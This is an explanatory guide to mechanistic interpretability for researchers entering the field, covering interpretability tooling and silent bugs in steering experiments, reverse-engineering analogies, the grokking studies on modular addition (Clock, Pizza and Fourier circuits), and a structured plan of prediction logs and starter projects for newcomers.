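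Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe Garçon, an Anthropic tool that runs the model on a server and lets researchers send hooks from a notebook without having to know which GPU holds which layer. The hooks can also do calculations on the server. For example, a hook can find the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly by keeping a running top ten while millions of texts pass through the model. Sending every activation back to the notebook would be orders of magnitude slower.

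Garçon took about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. The team soon used it for nearly all its interpretability work, even for models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because popular models were already loaded. Elhage and colleagues judge such tools by "time to first plot", how long a researcher waits for the first graph of a new experiment.

The engineering work has grown since then. In its May 2026 job posting for engineers, Anthropic mentions pipelines for petabytes of activations. It also compares training a dictionary to training a language model, with jobs that must stay stable across thousands of chips. The team runs its own version of the software that generates Claude's replies, so researchers can edit activations partway through a calculation. One example project is a system for steering models at scale in safety research. Some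 of these tools now support safety audits with deadlines. The earlier cases are still relevant, since Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool in June 2026.

### Errors that raise no exception

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or shows something obviously wrong, but the worst bugs in interpretability go unnoticed because the code still produces a reasonable-looking graph. In January 2026, Anthropic listed experience designing a codebase in which anyone can run experiments "without hitting bugs" as an advantage for engineers.

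The sample code in the Garçon note, for example, includes a function for ablating a neuron that takes the neuron's number as `mlp_idx` but sets the entry numbered `unit` to zero. In a fresh session, Python would stop with an error because `unit` doesn't exist. But a notebook keeps variables from earlier work. If a researcher had set `unit` to 7 an hour before, the function would ablate neuron 7 every time, whichever neuron they chose.

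Layer numbers cause similar trouble. In Hugging Face's widely used software, the list of recorded activations begins with the token vectors, before any layer has changed them. Entry 10 is therefore the output of the tenth layer, which is numbered 9 because layers are counted from zero. Someone who records entry 10 and then steers at layer 10 is one layer off. The experiment may still work, but less well, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

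The first token of a text can distort an average of activations. Its activation vector is often far longer than the others and points in much the same direction whatever the text is about. Suppose it has length 3,000, while the other vectors have lengths of about 100. It then adds 300 to the average in that direction in a 10-token prompt, but only 150 in a 20-token prompt. If the happy prompts are short and the sad ones long, subtracting the sad average from the happy one leaves a difference of 150 that comes from prompt length, not emotion. The resulting "happy" vector would mostly represent short prompts. The usual remedy is to leave the first token out of the average.

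A badly chosen steering coefficient, the number that multiplies the steering vector, can hide a real effect. If activations have lengths of about 100, adding a vector of length 1 will probably do nothing visible, and adding one of length 1,000 will probably produce nonsense. A researcher who tried only those two lengths would conclude that steering doesn't work.

### Debugging one steering experiment

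Suppose a researcher averages a small model's activations on 32 cheerful prompts, subtracts the average on 32 sad ones, and adds the resulting vector at a middle layer while the model writes replies. Another language model rates how cheerful the replies are, and the ratings don't change. The researcher could work through these checks in order:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
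|---|---|---|
| Attach a hook that returns the activations unchanged | The same next-token scores as without a hook | The hook changes the number format, or an old hook is still attached |
| Make the hook return zeros | Very different scores | The software ignores what the hook returns |
| Add the vector from the fifth token onwards and compare all activations with a normal run | No change in earlier layers or in the first four tokens; at the chosen layer, a change of exactly the coefficient times the vector | Wrong layer or wrong tokens |
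| Measure new cheerful and sad sentences along the vector | Higher values for the cheerful ones | Swapped labels, or an average that includes the first token |
| Have the rater score cheerful, gloomy and meaningless replies written by hand | High scores only for the cheerful ones | The rater rewards something else, such as exclamation marks |
| Try a range of negative and positive coefficients | Gloomier replies below zero, more cheerful ones above it, and nonsense at the extremes | The range is too narrow, or the model doesn't use this direction |
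| Repeat with random vectors of the same length | No consistent change in cheerfulness | Any large disturbance has the same effect |

The checks on the hook are like an engineer's unit tests, because each has one right answer that the researcher knows beforehand. The runs with different coefficients and random vectors are experiments, whose results could reasonably go either way. If the replies never become more cheerful, there may be a bug, or the model may not use that direction. The researcher can't tell which until the hook has passed its checks.

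Checking the hook first also saves time, because it takes a few seconds on a four-word prompt, while generating and rating hundreds of replies may take an hour. Engineers learn to reproduce a fault in the smallest possible case before they investigate it, and this habit transfers to interpretability research almost unchanged.

### How far a network resembles a compiled program

A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and comments, into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. Reverse engineers work out what a binary does without the source code. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares interpretability to this work. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to variables.

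The comparison with software suggests why it might be possible to understand a network. A program that checks a 20-character password has far too many possible inputs to test, but a reverse engineer can read its instructions and see that it compares the input with a stored value. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of what it does on every input. The comparison is also a reason not to expect a short explanation of a network, since nobody expects one for an operating system.

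Several reverse-engineering skills carry over directly. Reverse engineers step through a program and watch values in memory, much as interpretability researchers record activations. Reverse engineers also change an instruction to see what breaks, which resembles ablation. They compare two runs that differ in one input, and they look for routines they have seen in other programs, much as researchers looked for the repeated-sequence circuit in larger models.

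Nelson Elhage, a software engineer with some reverse-engineering experience, applied another programming habit in *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs. Programmers often hide how an object stores its data and let other code use it only through a few operations. Elhage treats the residual stream this way, with two operations. A "query" measures the activations along a direction, and an "update" adds a vector to them. An MLP neuron makes one query, applies a simple function to the result, and makes one update in proportion to the function's output. Because neither operation reads a single coordinate, the programmer has no reason to ask what an individual coordinate means.

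A reverse engineer working on a binary knows there is structure to recover, because someone divided the original source code into variables and functions. A neural network has no such source code, and its weights may not divide into parts with separate roles.

Variables are the bigger problem, because a line like `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. In a binary, each byte usually holds part of only one variable, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Olah points out that activation functions similarly make features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. It is as if one byte held traces of the user's age, the date and the screen's colour, and changing any of them disturbed the others.

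Transformers also have less distinct modules than conventional software. Reverse engineers can ignore a function that never runs on the input they are studying, but an ordinary transformer uses almost every weight to process every token. In *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025), an interview on the podcast Latent Space, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen gives the example of a neuron that contributes perhaps 5% to understanding English and also helps solve integrals and crack codes. It could look unimportant in every case, so deleting the neurons that seem least important might damage many abilities at once.

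Olah considers variables more important than modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". On this view, mechanistic interpretability depends on splitting activations into parts that can be understood separately. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to do that, and their mixed results are a reason not to rely too much on the analogy between neural networks and programs.

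In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers understood some parts of vision networks well enough to write the weights by hand. This is a demanding test, similar to an engineer rebuilding a component from its description to show that the description is complete. The largest circuit they had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

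### Where an engineer's habits mislead

Engineers may build infrastructure before anyone knows whether an idea works. Suppose a quick version of an experiment takes two days, a robust one takes 20, and one idea in five succeeds. Building the robust version first takes 100 days per success, while trying all five ideas quickly and rebuilding the one that works takes 30.

Anthropic's team also waits for signs that an idea works before investing heavily in its infrastructure. When the team first ran out of memory, it didn't yet know whether sparse autoencoders would work, so it used a quick method to find out instead of building a shuffle that could handle petabytes. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that experienced engineers take promising experiments that already work on 1,000 examples and make them run efficiently on millions.

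Researchers can also wait too long to rewrite slow code. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, Strad's summary of a discussion among Anthropic team members, reports that they think it is important to predict which code they will throw away and which they will keep using. If a slow shuffle adds three days to every experiment and a fast one takes two weeks to write, the rewrite saves more time than it took after five experiments. Safety audits need reliable tools, because a tool that fails the day before a deadline is no use, however little effort it took to build.

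A more serious mistake is to treat code that runs as a confirmed hypothesis. In most software, the specification defines success, so a program that passes a good set of tests is finished. A steering script can pass every test of its hook and still use a vector that represents something other than what the researcher thinks. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude in which a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was always on, and the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation. The demonstration worked, but Ameisen says the team later realised that the feature was closer to awe at the bridge's beauty than to the bridge itself.

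Ameisen also describes how the team tested whether Claude uses an intermediate step to answer a question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. The researchers found that features for Texas were active partway through, but these could have been a side effect of an answer Claude had memorised. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. When an engineer reports that an experiment worked, a manager can check whether the idea was really tested by asking what result would have shown it was wrong.

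Engineers used to detailed requirements may also wait for a specification. Research often doesn't have one, because the first results determine what the tool should do. Elhage and colleagues gave Garçon a flexible but somewhat clumsy basic interface, added a simpler one for common experiments, and planned further layers as they learned what researchers needed. A newcomer who asks for the final data format before writing anything may find that nobody knows it yet. It is usually better to make one rough graph in a day and ask the researcher what is missing.

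### What open tools have made unnecessary

When Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, there was good free software for training and using models but very little for examining their internals. Nanda wrote TransformerLens for that purpose and modelled its main features on Garçon. Newcomers therefore no longer have to write their own hook system for common open models. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* lists TransformerLens and a deep understanding of transformers as essential for interpretability.

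Running a very large model used to require a group of expensive GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two tools that remove this requirement for some open models. Researchers write interventions with NNsight, and NDIF runs them on a shared remote copy of the model. In 2025, Anthropic released a library for tracing circuits, with examples on the website Neuronpedia, where people can explore the resulting graphs without writing code.

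These tools save an individual researcher months of work, but they don't replace the engineers on a large team. They mostly work on models with public weights, and they don't organise petabytes of a company's own activations. They can also introduce silent errors. For example, TransformerLens's original loading function rearranges a model's weights by default. The predictions stay the same, but the activations may differ from the unmodified model's, so a researcher who uses activations from both versions together should first check that they match.

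### What engineers report about the move

Ameisen came from applied machine learning and fine-tuned commercial models at Anthropic before joining its interpretability team. In Ameisen's experience, getting an experiment to run and interpreting the result correctly are often harder than having the idea, and the most productive people find the shortest way to check an idea. Ameisen thinks this skill explains why colleagues can move between very different teams. Ameisen also found that interpretability has fewer concepts to learn than older fields such as physics, and that people can do useful work on a laptop with small open models.

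This supports the view that speed and debugging transfer well. But Ameisen already worked at Anthropic and knew machine learning, so the account is weak evidence of how hard the move would be for someone who has spent ten years on payment systems.

About a year after joining Anthropic's interpretability team, Elhage rewrote a transformer as an ordinary program in Rust, with explicit loops in place of most of the matrix notation, and thought such a version would have helped at the beginning. But Elhage didn't suggest that engineers could avoid the mathematics. Treating the same weights as matrices makes it easier to see structure that is obscure in the program, and Elhage switches between the two views as needed.

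People who succeed are more likely to be interviewed about it. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former developer reviews their failed attempt to move into AI safety the way a software team reviews a system failure. The postmortem concerns AI safety in general, and its author advises readers to look for a survey with a meaningful sample rather than base a decision on one person's story.

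## One small network studied by several disciplines

Physicists, computer scientists and interpretability researchers have all studied small networks that add two numbers modulo a fixed number. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The task barely changes from study to study, which makes it useful for comparing methods, although the networks differ in ways that turned out to matter.

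### The task and the training curve

The best-known version uses 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, few enough to test a trained network on all of them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800. It soon got all of these right, but only by memorising them, so its accuracy on the other 8,900 or so stayed low. Little seemed to change for thousands more passes through the same data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

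This is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), and found that smaller training sets needed more training before the network generalised. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the transformer architecture caused it, until others saw grokking in networks without attention.

### Predicting how much data a network needs

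In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied when a network generalises, using a toy model of ordinary addition with the numbers 0 to 9. Each number has a trainable vector. The model adds two of these vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, a small MLP that gives the answer.

Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 isn't. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input both times. A model that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will therefore also output 14 for 5 + 9. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a line in numerical order, any two pairs of numbers with the same total also have the same vector sum.

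Each pair of training examples with the same answer pulls the vectors towards even spacing. Liu and colleagues left out the decoder, treated the vectors like particles that exert forces on each other, and calculated that it takes about 40% of the 55 possible sums to force them into this arrangement. Trained networks also changed their behaviour at about 40%.

The team then varied the training settings and drew a phase diagram with four regions. Networks generalised promptly in one region, generalised late (grokking) in another, only memorised the training data in a third, and failed to fit it in the fourth. Grokking lay between prompt generalisation and memorisation, so the team suggested that it comes from badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, the delay disappeared when they used a lot of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

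The theory doesn't cover modular addition or explain what the decoder does. In the transformer, the team saw the number vectors form a circle as it generalised, but they didn't work out how the network used the circle to add.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

To answer that question, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors the network uses to represent numbers. The network used almost only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number n sits on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes around the circle k times.

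To add a and b, the network has to add their angles. With w = 2πk/113, the school formulas for this are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

and adds up these scores over its frequencies.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. Take 3 + 6, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1 each step is about 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The first formula gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. The candidates score as follows:

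| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The cosine of an angle reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which is the case for the correct answer at every frequency. A single frequency would be enough to pick out 2 here. But with a modulus of 113, each frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a little noise could rank it above the correct one. Adding several frequencies helps because their near misses differ. If the network's five frequencies have equal weight, an answer that is off by one gets a total of about −2, while the correct answer gets 5.

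The team tested this account by approximating the network's scores with a sum of five cosine terms, which explained 95% of their variance. Using that sum in place of the real scores lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores significantly worsened performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

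They then applied the same ablations to saved copies of the network from earlier in training, and found three stages. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit gradually took over, although the loss on unseen pairs hardly moved. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved.

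This explains the jump in a network that has already grokked, but it doesn't predict when another network will grok. To run these ablations, the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use. They also showed that the MLP's output contained the right products, but they didn't explain how neurons that only apply a ReLU could multiply.

### Writing the weights by hand

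In the same month, Andrey Gromov, who worked at Meta and in the University of Maryland's physics department, instead chose a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper (*Grokking modular arithmetic*, 2023). It has two layers and no attention, and each hidden neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU.

Squaring makes the multiplication easy. If a neuron receives cos x + cos y, its output includes

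2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y),

and cos(x + y) is the term needed for addition. Squaring also produces several unwanted waves. Gromov gave each neuron's two input waves random starting points, or phases, and set the phase of its output weights to their sum. The wanted waves then line up across neurons and reinforce each other, while the rest are out of step and mostly cancel. With enough neurons, a network with these weights answers every question correctly without any training. Trained networks followed the same rule for phases approximately.

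Gromov's experiments showed that neither earlier explanation of grokking covers every case. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Gromov's grokked without any. Gromov's network also had no trainable number vectors, so grokking can't always result from the competition between those vectors and a decoder that Liu and colleagues had used to explain it.

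Later researchers thought Gromov had too little evidence that trained networks follow the hand-written solution, because most of the checks concerned the frequencies and phases of the weights. Gromov also had no formula for modular multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one. The networks failed to learn some functions, such as n³ + nm² + m, for which accuracy on unseen pairs never rose above 1% even when Gromov trained on 90% of the table.

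### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked whether similar networks always learn the same algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gives every token equal weight. Ordinary attention can multiply, because a head scales one token's vector by a weight that depends on another token. With equal weights, the network can only average the two tokens' vectors before they reach the MLP.

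Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm that Nanda's team had found the Clock, and the one they found in the equal-attention network the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the MLP has to double that angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 30°, for example, the two are 0.37 and 0.5. The score for answer c is then

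|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor, the distance of the average from the centre, causes problems when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. When the team kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the network got just 32.8% of the answers right. Several circles together fix most of the errors, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

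The extra factor let the team test which algorithm a network used. When only one circle was left in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The team then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes and drew a phase diagram showing where each algorithm appeared.

Both algorithms require the numbers to lie on circles, but in most of the networks they didn't. Among one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34% passed the team's test for circles, and among deeper ones about 6–12% did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left most of these unexplained.

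### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong's team had run the MLP on every input and verified that it doubles the angle, but this doesn't explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how for networks with equal attention.

Each neuron has its own phase φ. Leaving aside the distance factor, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)], and it adds this to the score for answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). No single neuron doubles the angle. But the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. The exact area is

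(2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the score the network needs.

Yip and colleagues used this explanation to prove an upper limit on the MLP's error without running every input, applying the compact proofs approach described earlier. For the four frequencies in their main network, they proved that the error was at most 48–70% of the typical size of the integral. The real error was 3–5%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation contains useful information, but these limits were 11 to 16 times the real error, and the team didn't know how to account efficiently for errors that cancel.

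They also explained why the Clock formula fitted the full scores of this supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps the correct answer most when the two inputs are opposite each other, where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they hardly mattered, since the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it can stay the same even when the scores change a lot.

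Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, as the explanation requires. The other 51 departed from that pattern, most of them slightly.

### A common description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) looked for something all these networks have in common. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

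The theorem doesn't help with 113, which is prime. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. If the answer is 0, such a group could be 97, 105, 0, 8 and 16 at frequency 14, and 29, 71, 0, 42 and 84 at frequency 35. Only 0 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, after the exact cosets that other researchers had found in permutation networks.

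They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 11,300, nine are enough. Most researchers had likewise seen only a handful of frequencies. Networks like Gromov's use nearly all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding trainable number vectors or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few, but the team doesn't know why.

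The evidence covers far more networks than the earlier studies did, with one to four layers and many training settings. In most of them, the team could replace first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves without losing accuracy. But the description fits both the Clock and the Pizza, so it doesn't show which one a network uses. It also doesn't explain how a network combines two numbers, which the earlier researchers had worked hardest to find out.

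In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and concluded that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and examined the inputs to groups of MLP neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, with more than 99% of their variation in two dimensions. Averaging produces a disc, while the Clock algorithm would put every point on the rim.

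Researchers still use the older distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 on Zhong's main measure, where anything above 0.6 counts as a Clock. This result may be compatible with the disc, because the measure uses the network's final scores and the disc appears at an earlier step.

### What researchers now think causes grokking

Barez and colleagues summarise an explanation of grokking in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if researchers trained it further on too little data. Experiments confirmed this reversal, which is called "ungrokking".

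The right structure may be present long before the network generalises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that couldn't generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. They got only 0.40% of answers right. When the researchers extracted the phases from the weights and put them into idealised networks, accuracy rose to 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But the idealised networks also contain the researchers' knowledge of the algorithm, so the original networks may have been unable to use this structure.

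It is still unclear why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training until they have learned an algorithm that combines the neurons' outputs, much like votes, to choose the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that current theory assumes part of what it should explain, because it describes the weights as waves from the beginning.

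### Comparing the approaches

| Study | What it explained | Evidence it accepted | What later work changed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | How much data a network needs, and which settings delay generalisation | A calculated threshold that matched trained networks | Gromov saw grokking without trainable number vectors |
| Nanda and colleagues | The formula behind the scores, and the gradual progress before the jump | Fits to weights and activations, then ablations | Gromov's networks needed no weight decay; Yip's team explained the MLP in a related network |
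| Gromov | One exact set of weights that solves the task | A derivation, and similar phases in trained networks | A later study added multiplication; networks with trainable number vectors use far fewer frequencies |
| Zhong and colleagues | How scores differ when attention is equal | Rival formulas compared on the same scores, and many training runs | Yip's team explained the doubled frequencies; Moisescu-Pareja's team found the same disc in both networks |
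| Yip and colleagues | How ReLU neurons double an angle | A guarantee that doesn't require running every input | The guarantee is still much looser than the real error |
| McCracken and colleagues | What the different solutions share | Theorems, and fits across many architectures | The reason networks switch to fewer frequencies is unknown |

The links between these approaches and disciplines are only approximate. All six members of Liu's team listed MIT's physics department as their affiliation, and Gromov's affiliation was partly in physics. But affiliations don't show what people had studied, and most of the other teams were mixed. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark also worked on the Clock and the Pizza. Lawrence Chan worked with both Nanda and Yip, and Jason Gross brought experience of compact proofs to Yip's team. Fourier analysis is standard training in physics, mathematics and engineering.

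Interpretability experience may have mattered as much as a background in any earlier field. Nanda did most of the reverse-engineering in the 2023 study and wrote that it would never have happened without mentorship from Anthropic's interpretability team.

### Addition in language models

Language models have a harder task because they have to give the whole sum. A circle with a period of 10 can represent a number's last digit, but it puts 7 and 17 in the same place. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a direction that represents the number's size. Interventions showed that the models use this helix to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models do this with the Clock algorithm.

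*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less orderly account, attributing arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each follow a narrow rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work like entries in an addition table. One responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. This feature does addition modulo 10 by looking up the answer rather than rotating a circle. The lookup and rotation accounts may partly describe the same neurons, since a neuron active only near the peak of a wave with period 10 would look like a rule about last digits.

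Finding waves isn't enough to show that a model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number appears in ordinary text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit only from the transformer's vectors. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped. Fu and colleagues criticise several studies, including Nanda's, for inferring too much from waves alone. Their criticism is fair for the first step of Nanda's analysis, but the ablations provided separate evidence.

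The results from small networks seem to carry over best when a language model has to solve a modular problem. Some models split long numbers into three-digit tokens. To add 1,700 and 2,600, such a model has to compute the last token, 300, which is 700 + 600 modulo 1,000. Fu and colleagues found that models trained on sums like this developed circles. When each number fit in one token, the models could solve the task in several ways, and whether circles formed depended on the training method.

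Even then, a model may not learn a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, whose activations clearly contained the last digits of the two inputs but hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum. Improving the representation didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training.

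## Planning the move and checking old habits

Researchers from other fields should expect, in Nanda's words, to "relearn at least some of your instincts". The most practical way to identify them is to write down a prediction, run a small experiment within a few days, and check whether the prediction was right.

### Nanda's timetable

Nanda allows at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, for the basics. In that time a newcomer codes a small transformer and learns to use probes, activation patching and existing sparse autoencoders on a model such as GPT-2 Small. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects that take one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising. Someone working full time would start the first sprint after six to eight weeks, while someone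 with ten hours a week would need 20 weeks for the basics alone.

Nanda warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code. A newcomer who has spent an afternoon trying activation patching will find papers about it much easier to follow. Nanda suggests skimming most papers and reading at least one very carefully.

Short projects also suit the order in which people learn research skills. A newcomer can get better at debugging within hours, but needs months to learn which problems are worth choosing. Experienced scientists from other fields have often spent years choosing problems there, but have never run these experiments. Nanda finds that beginners often become confident in a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. Senior scientists may be even more prone to this because they have often been right before. It is safer to borrow the first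 few problems from a mentor or to extend a published result.

### Keeping a record of predictions

Before each experiment, the newcomer writes down the expected result, how confident they are, and what result would change their mind. A mentor should see the note before either of them sees the data. If a newcomer makes 20 predictions with 80% confidence in each, about 16 should come true. If only nine do, the newcomer's judgement isn't yet reliable in this field, and the 11 failures may have something in common, such as too much trust in toy models. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after every project reviewing what went wrong.

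Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar rule to AI research agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents had to describe and justify each method before testing it. The software then locked the description so that the agents couldn't change their reasons to fit the result.

### A first project for each field

A mentor should probably choose the first project, because newcomers tend to pick problems that suit their habits. A mathematician might choose a modular addition network and stop as soon as a formula fits. Each project in the table tests a belief that could mislead a newcomer from the corresponding field.

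| Coming from | Belief to test | Project | Result that should change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | If removing a part does no harm, the part does nothing | In one day, measure how much each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads adds to the next token's score, and how far the score falls without it | Some heads add a lot, but the score hardly falls without them |
| Physics | A rule from a toy model holds in a real one | In the toy model of superposition, features that never appear together tend to point in opposite directions. In three days, test this on 200 pairs of sparse-autoencoder features from a language model | Pairs that never appear together are at the same angles as pairs that often do |
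| Pure mathematics | A formula that fits the outputs describes the mechanism | In three days, train a small network to add modulo 59, write down an algorithm for it, and use that to predict the activations of 20 hidden neurons | The formula fits the outputs but not the neurons |
| Theoretical computer science | A problem that is hard in the worst case is hard here | In two days, remove heads from GPT-2 Small one at a time, keep those it needs to continue repeated sequences, and test them on new sequences | A small set of heads works on the new sequences |
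| Software engineering | If the code works, the idea is right | In three days, find a feature for Portuguese and steer with it | The feature detects Portuguese almost perfectly but steers no better than a random vector |

One result isn't enough to tell whether a habit is good or bad. In the physics project, for example, the autoencoder may have distorted the angles between features, and checking this would be a sensible next project. But someone who gets the result in the last column has seen the error in their own data, which is probably more convincing than reading about it.

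### The engineer's project, hour by hour

The controls for this project come from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents do interpretability research. An agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese, and searches a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that represents it best. The features come from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model that fits on a single large GPU, so a newcomer can attempt the same task.

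The newcomer needs 120 short texts: 30 in Portuguese, 30 in Spanish, 30 in English about Portugal or Brazil, and 30 in English about other things. Half of each group is for choosing a feature and the other half for testing it.

| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Write down a prediction: with the feature added, at least 20 of 40 replies will be in Portuguese, and with any random vector, at most 2 |
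| 1–5 | Load the model and the dictionary, and check the hook on a four-word prompt |
| 5–8 | Write the texts, and look for features that respond strongly to Portuguese and weakly to everything else |
| 8–9 | Test the best candidate on the unused texts |
| 9–11 | On five spare prompts, find the greatest steering strength that still gives coherent replies |
| 11–15 | Collect replies to 40 new English prompts with no vector, with the feature, and with each of five random vectors of the same length |
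| 15–18 | Read the replies and test one other explanation |
| 18–20 | Write a page about the result, and review the mistakes |

Each control rules out a different explanation. A feature for Romance languages would respond to the Spanish texts, and a feature for Portugal as a topic would respond to the English texts about Lisbon. The random vectors show whether any large disturbance makes the model stop replying in English. A language-detection program can count the Portuguese replies, but the newcomer should still read them, because the program may label nonsense as Portuguese.

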